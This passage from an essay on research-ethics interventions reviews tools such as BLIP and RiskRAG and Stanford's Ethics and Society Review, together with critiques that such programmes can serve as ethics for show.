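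BLIP, also from 2024, collects unwanted consequences of technology from online articles and sorts them into categories. In two studies with 15 computer science researchers, participants listed more consequences, and a wider variety, with BLIP than from memory or by searching the web. Some also found consequences for their current projects that they had never considered. As the interviews with university researchers suggested, ignorance is part of the problem, and this part seems fairly easy to reduce.

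RiskRAG, a tool from 2025, drafts the risk section of model cards, the documents that builders publish about their models. Its creators found that only 14% of model cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those copied the text from a small set of other cards. The tool draws on existing cards and about 600 real incidents. In a first test, 50 developers preferred its reports to standard model cards. In a second test, with 115 developers, designers and media professionals, it helped participants choose a model for a task more carefully.

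A longer section on risk is useful to readers, but a tool that assembles it from other people's incidents can't reveal a fault that only the builder has seen. It might even hide that the card lacks such knowledge, because a well-written list of general risks looks like the result of an investigation.

These trials have better comparisons than most of the larger programmes, but they measured much less. Participants listed harms or judged reports during a study, and nobody followed them for months afterwards to see whether they changed a product, tested it on the people at risk or wrote a paper. Farsight's trial involved people who build AI applications, so companies could plausibly use the tool. We still don't know what a team with a launch date would do with a long list of possible harms.

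### Whether the programmes excuse decisions already taken

Critics object that such programmes can make technology look more accountable than it is. By the time a social scientist asks about a particular gene or batch of chemicals, funders and managers have already decided what the laboratory is for. The social scientist may bring about small improvements while those larger decisions go unexamined, and policymakers can then say that someone is dealing with the ethics.

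Schuurbiers's study partly supports this. Most of the projects he observed depended on private money, and the students accepted that investors limited their freedom. Yet they objected to demands for social relevance because they thought academic research should be free. He got them to notice the contradiction, but he does not claim that this changed their research. He concedes that work in the laboratory would benefit from accompanying work in institutions and policy.

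Fisher and Guston reply that discussions in the laboratory can reveal larger problems. The group that couldn't decide how to dispose of its nanomaterials had found a gap in policy that officials might not have noticed without knowing what happens in the laboratory. This is a reasonable defence if somebody reports the problem to the officials.

The Ethics and Society Review comes earlier, when a project is easier to change, but it is open to a similar objection. Researchers who intend to change nothing still have a reason to take part, because the review may protect them from criticism. In the survey, 73% of researchers agreed that it made public criticism of their project less likely, including everyone whose proposal the panel had sent back. The panel eventually supported every proposal in its first year.

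The panel also let some weak arguments pass. One team developing AI to analyse satellite images and similar data wrote that authoritarian states were unlikely to need its help with surveillance because they already had the resources. Panel members pointed out that this relied on an assumption about what such states would find attractive, but did not require a reply.

Bernstein and colleagues say the panel is meant to improve projects, not to stop every one that carries a risk. After early applicants tried to argue their risks away, the organisers began to require specific ways of reducing them. They regard a recommendation against funding as a last resort, though at least one panel member wanted to veto several projects. They also accept that too gentle a panel could become "ethicswashing", or ethics for show.

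Twenty of the 26 researchers agreed at least somewhat that the panel should be given the power to reject proposals, and only one disagreed. Some engineers worried in interviews that a project's social value would start to count alongside its scientific merit. By 2026 the Stanford institute listed the panel's recommendations among its seven criteria for choosing grants.

Waeiss and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, warn that if the programme grew, reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would take a great deal of academics' time, and the process could become a checklist. They suggest rewarding ethical conduct in decisions about tenure and promotion, and paying for expensive precautions through larger grants. Both ideas address the lack of credit that researchers complain about in interviews. A university that wanted its researchers to study the risks of their own systems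 more often could also count a follow-up study of an old system as heavily as a paper on a new one.

One medical researcher questioned the panel's authority. An ordinary ethics board that approved too many harmful experiments would be in serious trouble, but the Stanford panel would face no comparable consequences. Bernstein and colleagues expect that the panel will sometimes miss a harm, such as racial bias in a program that decides which patients to treat first. They suggest that it might then publish a short statement admitting the problem and consider how to do better.
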